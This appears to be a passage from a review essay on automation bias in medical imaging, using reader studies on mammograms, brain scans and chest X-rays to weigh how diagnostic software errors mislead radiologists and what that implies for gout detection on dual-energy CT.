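odds after both = odds before × likelihood ratio of the first × likelihood ratio of the second, given the first

Agarwal and colleagues found two errors, one of which they call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the software's opinion as independent of their own, even though the two overlapped because both were based on the same X-ray.

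The other error was giving the software's evidence too little weight. The researchers fitted this formula to the radiologists' answers:

log(final odds) = d × log(odds from own reading) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the software's output)

A reader who followed Bayes' rule would have d = 1 and b = 1, and would use the likelihood ratio given what they had already seen. The best-fitting model had d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, and used a likelihood ratio that ignored the overlap. Versions that allowed for the overlap fitted much worse. These are averages, and the weights varied between radiologists.

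### How a reader can underweight software and still follow it wrongly

Agarwal and colleagues call giving software too little weight automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias, because they define automation bias by comparing the weights a reader gives to the two sources. But a reader who underweights the software can still make a commission error, because that is a single wrong answer and a small influence from the software can be enough to cause it. In an invented example of 1,000 patients, some have a suspicious green spot, and some receive a middling score from a program that estimates the chance of gout.

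| | Gout | Gout with a middling score | No gout | No gout with a middling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader sees a suspicious spot | 160 | 32 | 120 | 60 |
| Reader sees no suspicious spot | 40 | 20 | 680 | 20 |
| All patients | 200 | 52 | 800 | 80 |

A middling score is evidence against gout in patients with a suspicious spot, even though it looks like evidence for gout when all patients are counted. Real deposits usually score higher, so among patients with a suspicious spot, a middling score is less common in those with gout (20%) than in those without (50%), a likelihood ratio of 0.4. Among all patients, the figures are 26% and 10%, a likelihood ratio of 2.6.

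A reader who has seen a suspicious spot should start at a 57% probability of gout (160 of 280 patients) and drop to 35% after the middling score (32 of 92). Ignoring the overlap but giving the score full weight would raise the reader's estimate to 78%. With the weights Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the final odds are 1.33^0.88 × 2.6^0.26 = 1.65, or 62%. The reader has moved only slightly towards the software, but the estimate has risen when it should have fallen. If the reader reports gout at 60% or above, that small rise would turn a negative report into a positive one.

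In this example, the reader's caution limited the damage. Training that only encouraged readers to trust the software more would push this reader towards 78%. Readers would also need to learn which part of the software's output was new information.

Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern. They compared how strong the software's evidence looked on its own with what it added to the radiologist's reading. Error is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a negative change means improvement.

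| Evidence in isolation, compared with what it added | Share of assessments | Change in error with software |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no stronger | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Same direction, but stronger | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The large improvement in a quarter of the assessments almost exactly offset the smaller losses in the rest. The researchers estimated these categories from the radiologists' reported probabilities, which may not capture everything a radiologist noticed. The software gave probabilities without marking anything on the X-ray, so the figures may not apply to a program that highlights green spots. The error could still occur with any program that analyses the same scan as the reader.

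Software can lead readers to abandon correct diagnoses even when it helps on average. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, residents using software to read children's X-rays corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and abandoned a correct one in 1.5%.

Confident people are less likely to follow software, whether it is right or wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a decision experiment outside radiology, found that each extra point of initial confidence lowered the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. Participants knew the advice was right about 76% of the time, but it raised their accuracy only from 37.0% to 49.8%, so many of them rejected advice that would have helped. Explaining the advice did not raise accuracy further, although confidence rose over the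 experiment.

Confidence therefore helps protect against wrong output only if it is well founded. Martin tested this on the 227 chest radiologists, using 15 findings instead of the two in Agarwal and colleagues' main analysis. With software, their accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with better calibration gained more, by 0.49 percentage points for each standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93). The association disappeared when Martin did not adjust for accuracy, and it was not significant with another common measure of calibration, so it is weak evidence for predicting which gout readers would benefit.

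## What readers do when the software is wrong

Wrong output can change what even experienced readers report, though the size of the effect varies widely between studies. Researchers have measured it by showing readers false marks, which can cause commission errors, and scans on which the software missed something, which can cause omission errors. Most of these experiments used mammograms, the others used brain scans, written case descriptions or tissue samples, and none used images of gout.

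### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, showing them suggestions that seemed to come from a new AI system but actually came from the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The group sizes and experience levels below come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

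| Average experience with mammograms | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestion was right, radiologists with five months of experience did almost as well as those with eleven years, so the beginners were probably relying on it heavily. On the 12 mammograms where it was wrong, the beginners chose the correct category for only two or three. They were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They typically rated the system's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own skill at 2.

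The difference between the last two columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes the benefit of right ones. Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms unaided, but residents with similar experience in a study by Cîrlig and colleagues matched the experts' category 46.6% of the time without software, which gives a rough baseline. If Dratsch and colleagues' beginners would have done about as well alone, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 33 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 27. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the rest.

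### False marks on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 MRI scans of the brain. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with a commercial program's marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. In each session, half of the scans had the marks. Ten scans contained a false mark, usually on a normal loop or branch of an artery.

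The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm) and said what follow-up they would recommend. The first four columns of figures cover the ten false marks. Three radiologists in each group assessed each mark.

| Experience | Rated 1, unaided | Rated 1, aided | MRI advised, unaided | MRI advised, aided | Real aneurysms found, unaided | Real aneurysms found, aided |
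|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a year or so in neuroradiology | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 69% | 100% |
| Qualified radiologists | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 97% | 97% |
| Qualified neuroradiologists | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 94% | 97% |

Only the inexperienced group changed significantly, both in its ratings (p = 0.002) and in the follow-up it advised (p = 0.005). Each group had three people, so one unusually trusting or sceptical reader could have altered the pattern.

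Most of the ratings that rose had started at 1, the lowest rating. That seems to conflict with the finding that confident people resist advice, but readers may also give a 1 to an artery they hardly noticed. The mark would then have made them examine it properly for the first time, and a normal loop can look suspicious when someone has just pointed it out.

Diagnostic accuracy alone would have understated the effect. The inexperienced readers' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.20), but they advised more than twice as many MRI scans. Many of their ratings moved only from "certainly absent" to "likely absent", which still counted as a correct negative.

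The same three readers also gained the most from correct marks. The scans contained 12 aneurysms, so together the readers had 36 chances to find one. They succeeded in 25 without the program (a sensitivity of 69%) and in all 36 with it. In this set of cases, the program therefore led them to make 11 more correct detections and to advise 12 more unnecessary MRI scans.

That balance would be much worse in ordinary practice, where aneurysms are rarer. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people have an aneurysm and that software has 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity. Among 1,000 people, it would then mark about 18 of the 20 with an aneurysm and 162 of the 980 without one. If inexperienced readers responded as they did in the experiment, they would find five or six more aneurysms and advise about 65 more unnecessary MRI scans. Kim and colleagues say 11.3% of marked scans would contain an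 aneurysm, but under their assumptions the figure is 18 ÷ 180, or 10%.

All three groups read faster with the program, by 19% to 28%, even though half of the scans had false marks. How they saved the time matters, because the experiment did not test aneurysms that the program missed. Many of the radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the program to miss very little, and showed little concern about missed aneurysms. Readers also said that having the program's results encouraged complacency.

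### When the category is right and the decision is wrong

Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' study said they would feel obliged to follow up a software mark they did not believe, for fear of legal trouble. A wrong mark can therefore change a patient's care even when the reader judges the image correctly.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested this with 20 radiology residents, who read written reports of 15 invented breast cases but did not interpret any images. Each report came with a cancer risk labelled as an AI estimate. Some residents saw an estimate that fitted the case, and others saw one that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and a next step, such as a biopsy or a routine screening appointment.

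| Residents | Right category, good estimate | Right category, wrong estimate | Right next step, good estimate | Right next step, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 43 of 75 | 29 of 75 | 58 of 75 | 34 of 75 |
| Years 4 and 5 | 66 of 75 | 64 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 67 of 75 |

For the cancer cases, the junior residents chose the right next step 23 times out of 25 when the estimate was good and 12 times out of 25 when it was wrong. Senior residents' choices hardly changed. They also noticed the wrong estimates, since their typical confidence dropped from 5 out of 5 for good estimates to 1 for wrong ones, while the juniors' dropped only from 4 to 3.

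When the estimate was wrong, the residents still chose the right category in 93 answers, but in 18 of those (19.4%) they chose the next step that the estimate implied. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that the reverse, a wrong category with the right next step, occurred in only 4.3% of answers. They conclude that decisions about patients are especially vulnerable.

The 4.3% does not fit the paper's totals. Residents chose the right next step in 101 of the 150 answers with a wrong estimate. At most 75 of those (93 minus 18) can have had the right category, so at least 26 answers, or 17%, combined a wrong category with the right next step. The residents might also have made some of the 18 mistakes with a good estimate. The stronger evidence is that the junior residents' correct next steps fell by 24 answers, while their correct categories fell by 14.

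The equivalent in gout would be a radiologist who correctly thinks a green spot in the Achilles tendon is an artefact but recommends urate-lowering treatment because a program reports a high chance of gout. A reader study that recorded only the diagnosis, as the Mayo trial did, would not detect this error.

### Cancers the software did not mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how readers respond to missing marks as well as false ones. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without software. Six weeks later they read them again with Lunit's commercial program, which gives suspicious areas a score from 0 to 100 and marks those that score at least 10.

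The researchers chose cases on which the program was often wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 of them and put a false mark on 14 healthy women's mammograms. It was right about another 26 cancers and six healthy women. On the cancers it had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the falsely marked mammograms, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Converted to counts, those percentages give the following results for the median reader:

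| Cases with wrong output | Unaided | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, of 14 the software missed | 10 | 5.5 |
| Healthy women recalled for tests, of 14 with a false mark | 11 | 8.5 |

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a p-value of 0.002 for the fall in sensitivity. If the researchers used the exact form of their test, a value that low with ten readers means that all ten found fewer of these cancers with the software.

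Because everyone read unaided first, the software may not have caused the whole change. Practice usually makes readers better at finding cancer, so it is unlikely to explain such a large fall in sensitivity. But readers may have become less inclined to recall women in the second round for other reasons, such as having found the first round's cases tiring or artificial. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and both happened here. A second group that read the cases twice without software would have shown how much of the change came from repetition.

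The readers recalled 8.5 of the 14 healthy women whom the software had falsely marked. That was fewer than before, but they were still more likely to recall one of these women than a woman whose cancer the software had missed. This result is less reassuring than Hall (2026) suggests in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, which tells radiologists that false marks pose comparatively little risk to their judgment.

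Some of those false marks also had low scores. AuntMinnie describes a healthy woman's mammogram with marks scoring 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area for recall without the software, but only two did so with it. A reader who was already worried about an area could reasonably have taken a score of 35 as evidence against cancer, even though the researchers counted the mark as a false positive.

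### What the eye tracker recorded

Taib and colleagues also recorded the readers' fixations, the brief pauses of the eyes on one spot. On cancers the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). On cases the software had falsely marked, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the software and 0.56 without it (p < 0.01). AuntMinnie reports the duration result for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports it for the false marks.

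The researchers interpret the drop in fixations as a sign of reduced search effort. But the drop amounts to less than one fixation over a 25-second reading, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half.

A reader can miss a cancer in ways that hardly affect these averages. In a search error, the reader's eyes never reach the cancer. In a recognition error, they pass over it too quickly for the reader to recognise it. In a decision error, the reader looks at it for long enough but judges it harmless. If a reader judges a faint shadow harmless because the software did not mark it, that is a decision error, and the total number of fixations may not change.

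According to Hall's report, Taib and colleagues found that readers searched differently only when the software's output was wrong. This is hard to explain when the software leaves a mammogram unmarked, because the reader cannot tell whether it has missed a cancer or correctly found nothing. If seeing no marks makes readers search less, it should do so in both cases. The test set included only six healthy women whose mammograms the software correctly left unmarked, so the researchers could easily have missed a change in those cases.

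### A narrower search that found more cancer

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) found that software narrowed radiologists' search and improved their accuracy. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, 75 of them with cancer, both with and without a program called Transpara.

| | Unaided | With software |
|---|---|---|
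| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Reading time (seconds) | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| Share of the breast covered by fixations | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the cancer (seconds) | 4.4 | 5.4 |

The improvement in AUC was statistically significant, but the changes in sensitivity (p = 0.06) and specificity (p = 0.46) were not. AUC can improve even if few recall decisions change, because it measures only ranking.

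Unaided readers found 82% of the cancers while fixating on or near only 11% of the breast, so they must have used peripheral vision to choose where to look. The fall in coverage from 11.1% to 9.5% with the software therefore does not mean that readers left a further 1.6% of the breast unseen. Gommers and colleagues also found no significant difference in search, recognition or decision errors when readers used the software, according to *Sharper Screening AI Boosts Radiologist Accuracy and Focus*.

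The program first showed the radiologists in this study a risk category for the whole examination, and they could then click a button to see the marked areas. According to the researchers, as reported by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, readers began with their usual search and focused on the marked areas only after clicking. They also spent less time on examinations in the low-risk category and more on those in the medium-high category. This saves effort when the category is right, but readers spend less time on an examination showing cancer if the program wrongly rates it low-risk.

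The software's own accuracy largely explains the conflict with Taib and colleagues' results. Suppose readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on cancers that the software misses, as in the Taib study. If the software marks 90 of 100 cancers, readers find about three fewer of the other ten, and a gain of four points on the marked cancers would offset this. In the Taib test set, the software marked only 26 of 40 cancers, so readers would have needed a gain of about 17 points on those to break even. Looking mainly at the areas the software marks can therefore improve results with one set of cases and worsen them with another.

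Evidence from real screening suggests that accurate software does more good than harm. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, compares the experiments on wrong output with MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. If they had often overlooked unmarked cancers, more cancers should have been found between screening appointments, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 without it. Even with an overall benefit, some women could be worse off because a reader trusted an unmarked image.

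### When half of the cases are cancer

Readers also adjust to how often they expect to find disease. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used 758 old screening mammograms, half from women with cancer. Three radiologists read them in pairs, discussed any that looked suspicious and decided whom to recall. They did this first without software, then six weeks later with a Lunit program. The table compares their decisions with those made at the original screening.

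| | Women with cancer recalled (of 379) | Healthy women not recalled (of 379) | Correct in total (of 758) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 373 | 605 |
| Study, unaided | 307 | 255 | 562 |
| Study, with software | 284 | 326 | 610 |
| Software alone | 261 | 364 | 625 |

Nobody told the radiologists how many of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised cancer was common among these women and began to recall them on weaker evidence. This would explain why they found 75 more cancers than the original readers but also recalled many more healthy women. The original readers also had earlier images and medical histories, and their decisions affected real patients.

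The software moved the radiologists back towards its own, higher threshold for recall. They recalled 71 fewer healthy women but also 23 fewer women with cancer. With the software, they missed 39 cancers that they had recalled unaided, and recalled 16 that they had missed unaided.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of automation bias. The first is a shift in how much evidence a reader demands, which reduces one type of error and increases the other. The second is copying the software's mistakes, which only adds errors. A hospital might welcome the shift if its readers were recalling too many healthy people, and it could choose the software's threshold with that in mind. Taib and colleagues found fewer recalls among both healthy women and women with cancer, which could partly reflect such a shift.

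After seeing the software's output, the radiologists changed 168 readings from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive. In 57 of the 168, the woman had cancer. All but seven of the 168 had been in BI-RADS category 3, the least suspicious category that the radiologists counted as positive. They almost never changed a category 4 or 5 reading to negative.

Radiologists wrongly dropped a cancer in about 5% of readings both for distorted tissue, a subtle sign (10 of 202), and for calcifications, an obvious one (12 of 215). These counts do not support the paper's claim that radiologists were more likely to be misled about subtle signs than obvious ones. They did abandon distortions more often (46 readings, compared with 17 for calcifications), but they were usually right to do so.

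For gout, the category 3 result is more useful. A radiologist is unlikely to dismiss a large tophus because the Jeonbuk program labelled it an artefact, but could much more easily dismiss a tiny green spot they already doubted.

Readers can also become less attentive when they expect disease to be rare. In an editorial quoted in Hall's 2025 article, the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe notes that readers miss a larger share of cases as prevalence falls. Only about 0.4% of women in a North American screening programme have cancer, compared with half of the women in the Gommers and Al-Bazzaz studies, so both studies may underestimate the share of cancers that readers miss in routine screening. Prevalence in gout clinics is closer to that in the experiments. For example, 60% of patients in the ultrasound study by Pattamapaspong and colleagues had gout.

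### Why false marks misled some readers and not others

False marks led inexperienced readers in Kim and colleagues' study to advise more scans, whereas readers in Taib and colleagues' study recalled fewer of the women whose images were falsely marked. Experience explains part of the difference. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and Kim's most experienced group did not become more suspicious either.

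*Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue with and without AI advice. Those with more professional experience or more confidence in their own ability relied less on the advice, but wrong advice still overturned correct first judgments at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experience therefore protects readers only partly, as the 45.5% accuracy of Dratsch's most experienced group also suggests.

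The readers' unaided performance may matter just as much. Without software, Kim's inexperienced readers rated 19 of the 30 false-mark sites as certainly normal, which left plenty of room for the marks to raise suspicion. In the Taib study, the median unaided reader already recalled 11 of the 14 healthy women, so false marks could have added at most three recalls, while there was much more room for recalls to fall. Taib's test set was therefore poorly suited to detecting harm from false marks, whatever its readers' experience.

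The displays also differed. Lunit marks came with a score, so readers could treat a 35 differently from a 95. Kim and colleagues describe outlines around suspected aneurysms but no scores, so a reader would have had less reason to treat one mark as weaker than another. Kim's readers were also told to look at the marks before the original images, and five correct examples beforehand had encouraged them to trust the program. Readers who see a mark before searching the images themselves have no opinion of their own to compare it with, so they have to argue themselves out of it.

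The consequences of a mistake may also have influenced how readers responded. Kim's radiologists agreed that missing an aneurysm was far worse than raising a false alarm, and an extra MRI scan seems minor compared with a fatal bleed. A radiologist who suspects gout might similarly accept an unnecessary fluid test to avoid missing the disease, but treating a patient for years because of an artefact would be a much more serious mistake than ordering that test.

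Readers may treat advice from software differently from advice from colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, readers gave a second opinion on mammograms after either a person or an AI program had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly identified, and final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%). Sánchez, however, describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

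Readers who are too sceptical of the software can dismiss correct marks. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, readers settling disagreements overruled the AI on some women who were later found to have cancer. In about half of these cases, the AI had marked the right place. Making readers more doubtful of every mark would therefore prevent some commission errors but also lead them to ignore some correct marks.

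### How far the results apply to gout

Sánchez objects that the error rates in these experiments were much higher than in clinical use. In the Dratsch study, 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. In the Kim study, half of the scans had a false mark, and in the Taib study, the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases. Researchers need plenty of errors to study how readers respond to them, but readers may behave differently when errors are rare.

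The objection is weaker for gout software, which may well be wrong that often. When Bongartz and colleagues counted green anywhere in the scanned area, 18 of their 41 patients without gout had a positive scan. A program that marked every green spot would therefore put a false mark on 44% of such scans, close to the 50% in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The Jeonbuk program rejects 18.5% of small urate deposits. These figures come from selected patients, but they suggest that a radiologist using current gout software would encounter errors regularly.

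Frequent errors could also make readers more careful. The radiographers in the study by Rainey and colleagues lost some of their trust in software that was often wrong. People have less reason to check software that is nearly always right. In an editorial described in Hall's 2026 article, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers used to good performance may not notice when a software or scanner update makes performance worse. A much better gout program might cause fewer errors overall but make each remaining one harder to catch.

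Mammography and dual-energy CT also differ in a way relevant to omission errors. Taib and colleagues' unaided readers saw unmarked mammograms, but the Mayo trial's unaided readers saw scans that software had already coloured. A radiologist may pay less attention to a sparse deposit left uncoloured on such a scan than to the same deposit on a plain grey one. To measure this, researchers would have to compare radiologists' readings of the same scans in grey alone and in colour.

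## Reading order, display and checks that limit over-reliance

Some of the software's marks will be wrong, but hospitals can decide when readers see its output, how the screen displays it and what happens when a reader disagrees with it. Experiments on mammograms and chest X-rays suggest that some ways of displaying the output make readers less influenced by its errors, and that reading the scan before seeing the output gives little protection by itself. No study appears to have tested these safeguards on images of gout.

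### Five ways to combine a reader and software

*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, lists four ways to use software alongside a radiologist: as first reader, concurrent reader, second reader or triage tool. A fifth way is to divide the cases so that software decides some of them alone.

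| Arrangement | How it works | Error it mainly invites |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | Software marks the scan and the clinician starts from the marks | Omission, because unmarked areas get little attention |
| Concurrent aid | The marks stay on screen while the clinician reads the whole scan | Commission and omission, because the clinician forms no separate opinion |
| Second reader | The clinician reads alone and then sees the output | Commission, when the clinician gives up a correct answer |
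| Triage | Software decides which scans the clinician reads first | Omission, when a low priority leads to a hasty reading |
| Divided cases | Software decides some cases and clinicians decide the others | Any mistake the software makes alone, because nobody checks it |

Using software as a second reader, after the clinician has searched the whole image, should best protect the clinician's own search. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on cancers that the software had missed, and reading the image first should reduce that drop. But a second look takes time, and the clinician may still drop a correct finding because the software did not mark it.

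Triage is less useful in gout than in emergencies such as a brain bleed, where an hour's delay can matter. Readers can also take a scan's priority as a hint about the diagnosis. In a study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists spent less time on mammograms that software had placed in a low-risk category.

### Dividing cases between software and readers

Agarwal and colleagues used data from their chest X-ray experiment to work out who should decide each case, given the software's prediction: a radiologist alone, the software alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. They weighed accuracy against the cost of the radiologist's time and assumed the software was free to run. For most patients, the best choice was the radiologist alone or the software alone.

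The main obstacle was that the radiologists ignored the overlap between the software's evidence and their own. If their only error had been giving the software too little weight, seeing its prediction would still have improved their diagnoses. Assistance would be the best choice for many more patients if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, so better training could increase how often it should be used.

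Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of that paper, has also argued for separate roles for AI and radiologists in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol. The Radiological Society of North America's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three models. Software could prepare the patient's history before the radiologist reads the scan, the radiologist could read first and leave the report to software, or the hospital could allocate whole cases. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* lists three ways to allocate cases: software rules out normal ones, or the hospital assigns readers by risk or by complexity. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes to test these proposals.

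Current gout software is poorly suited to deciding cases alone. The Mayo program cannot, because it does not determine whether a green spot is urate. The Jeonbuk program gives a diagnosis, but it missed six of the 47 people with gout. It correctly cleared 27 people without gout, so 18% of its 33 negative results were wrong. If a hospital had let the program clear those scans alone, no radiologist would have reviewed the six missed cases.

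### Reading before seeing the output

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment on reading order by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three rounds, at least a month apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the BI-RADS category suggested by software in the second, and saw the suggestion with a heatmap in the third. The researchers moved 30% of the suggestions by one category without telling the radiologists.

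In both aided rounds, the radiologists saw some suggestions before answering and others afterwards. The table shows how often they followed the altered suggestions.

| When the altered suggestion appeared | Followed, no heatmap | Followed, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's answer | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After the radiologist's answer | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

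Answering before seeing the suggestion made almost no difference. The comparison may overstate the benefit of answering first, because the two rows measure slightly different things. When the suggestion came first, a radiologist who would have chosen the altered category anyway could count as having followed it, which is plausible because radiologists often differ by one category. When the suggestion came second, the researchers were looking for changes from a correct answer to the altered one.

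In a randomised trial outside imaging, 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic problems with an AI system that provided its opinion either before or after they gave theirs. They were right 85% of the time when the AI opinion came first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The order again mattered little, but these averages do not show how the clinicians responded to wrong advice.

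Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, nevertheless calls reading first the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer. The Milan results give that claim little support. A better reason to read first is that a written first answer later shows whether the software changed the reader's mind and whether the change was for the better.

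### Heatmaps and other explanations

The radiologists in Milan followed wrong suggestions about half as often when they had heatmaps. But the heatmaps always came in the last round, when the radiologists had already seen every mammogram twice. Practice alone may not explain the improvement, since Agarwal and colleagues found that it made their radiologists faster but saw no sign that it improved their accuracy. Growing distrust could also have played a part, because each radiologist in Milan had already seen 60 altered suggestions in the second round.

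The researchers' adjusted analysis points to a smaller benefit than the raw counts. It gave an odds ratio of 0.56 for suggestions that came first. Applying that ratio to a rate of 36.1%, or odds of 0.565 (0.361 ÷ 0.639), gives odds of 0.316, which is a rate of about 24%. That would be a fall of a third, compared with a half in the raw counts.

The way the researchers created errors may also have helped. They altered the suggested category, but Grad-CAM draws its heatmap from the network's own calculation. If they left the heatmaps unchanged, some would have conflicted with the altered suggestion and given the radiologist a clue. When a network makes a real mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and may fit the wrong answer.

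The two least experienced radiologists benefited most from the heatmaps. When the suggestion came first, they followed 25 of 60 altered suggestions without heatmaps and 12 of 60 with them. The two most experienced still followed about one in six altered suggestions with heatmaps. With only two people in each group, these differences may reflect the individuals more than their experience.

Other experiments give less reason to rely on explanations. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) compared several displays for chest X-rays, including heatmaps and a design that retrieved similar images. When the software was wrong, clinicians' accuracy was about the same with every display and with no software. Wrong output therefore did little harm for the explanations to prevent. The cases the software got wrong were also harder for clinicians working alone.

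Students in Rainey and colleagues' study saw heatmaps as well as diagnoses, but their accuracy still fell when the software was wrong. In an earlier experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues, annotations on chest X-rays clearly helped doctors who were not radiologists, while radiologists improved only slightly (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*).

Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammography experiment with false suggestions, told RSNA that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias. This was his opinion, and related results are discouraging. A red reliability label hardly deterred the first-year residents in Vuskov and colleagues' knee study, and the percentages in Rainey and colleagues' study could be badly misleading. A probability can help only if it is well calibrated and the reader uses it.

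Pesapane's commentary warns that a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the software's output but doesn't explain why, and that a heatmap can make a wrong output more convincing. Pesapane advises readers to treat the heatmap as a prompt to look at the image again and never as reassurance that the output is correct.

### A box on the image and a record in the file

An experiment with six radiologists in Rhode Island tested two simpler safeguards. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session had no software. In the other three, the radiologists saw results that seemed to come from AI programs but came from the researchers, who made 12 of the 90 wrong.

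In one session, the researchers said they would delete the software's results. In the other two, they said they would keep the results in the patient's file, and in the last of these a box also surrounded any suspicious area. The researchers excluded one radiologist who saw through the cover story. The table shows the other five radiologists' estimated error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong results.

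| | Cancers missed when software said "normal" (4 X-rays) | Unneeded CT advised when software said "abnormal" (8 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The box reduced missed cancers (p = 0.04) but did not significantly reduce unneeded scans (p = 0.19). Deleting the results significantly reduced unneeded scans (p = 0.03) but not missed cancers (p = 0.13). The groups of readings were small. Five radiologists reading four X-rays make 20 readings, so the box's benefit amounts to two or three fewer missed cancers. With either safeguard, the radiologists still made far more errors than they had alone.

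The box's benefit for missed cancers is surprising, because the software had called those X-rays normal and drawn no box on them. The researchers suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice could also explain the benefit, since the session with boxes always came last.

Brady and colleagues describe a test of lung nodule detection software in which a plain text result improved readers' performance but marks on the image did not, even though many radiologists preferred the marks. Marks seem more useful on DECT, where a foot may contain dozens of green spots and a radiologist given only the result "gout" would not know which ones to check.

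Keeping the AI results may make readers feel that disagreeing with them is riskier. Two radiologists in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study raised this concern. But a department that deletes the results cannot later check whether they misled anyone. A separate quality log might solve this where the law allows it, but readers who know about the log may behave as if the results were in the patient's file.

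### What a log of disagreements can miss

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists who used software to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patient mortality did not change.

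The radiologists may have learned when the software was right, or they may have become too busy to check it. The rejection rate alone cannot separate these explanations. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive results, while others accepted nearly all of them.

When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not found, both found no clot on 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment could also have cleared some of the clots.

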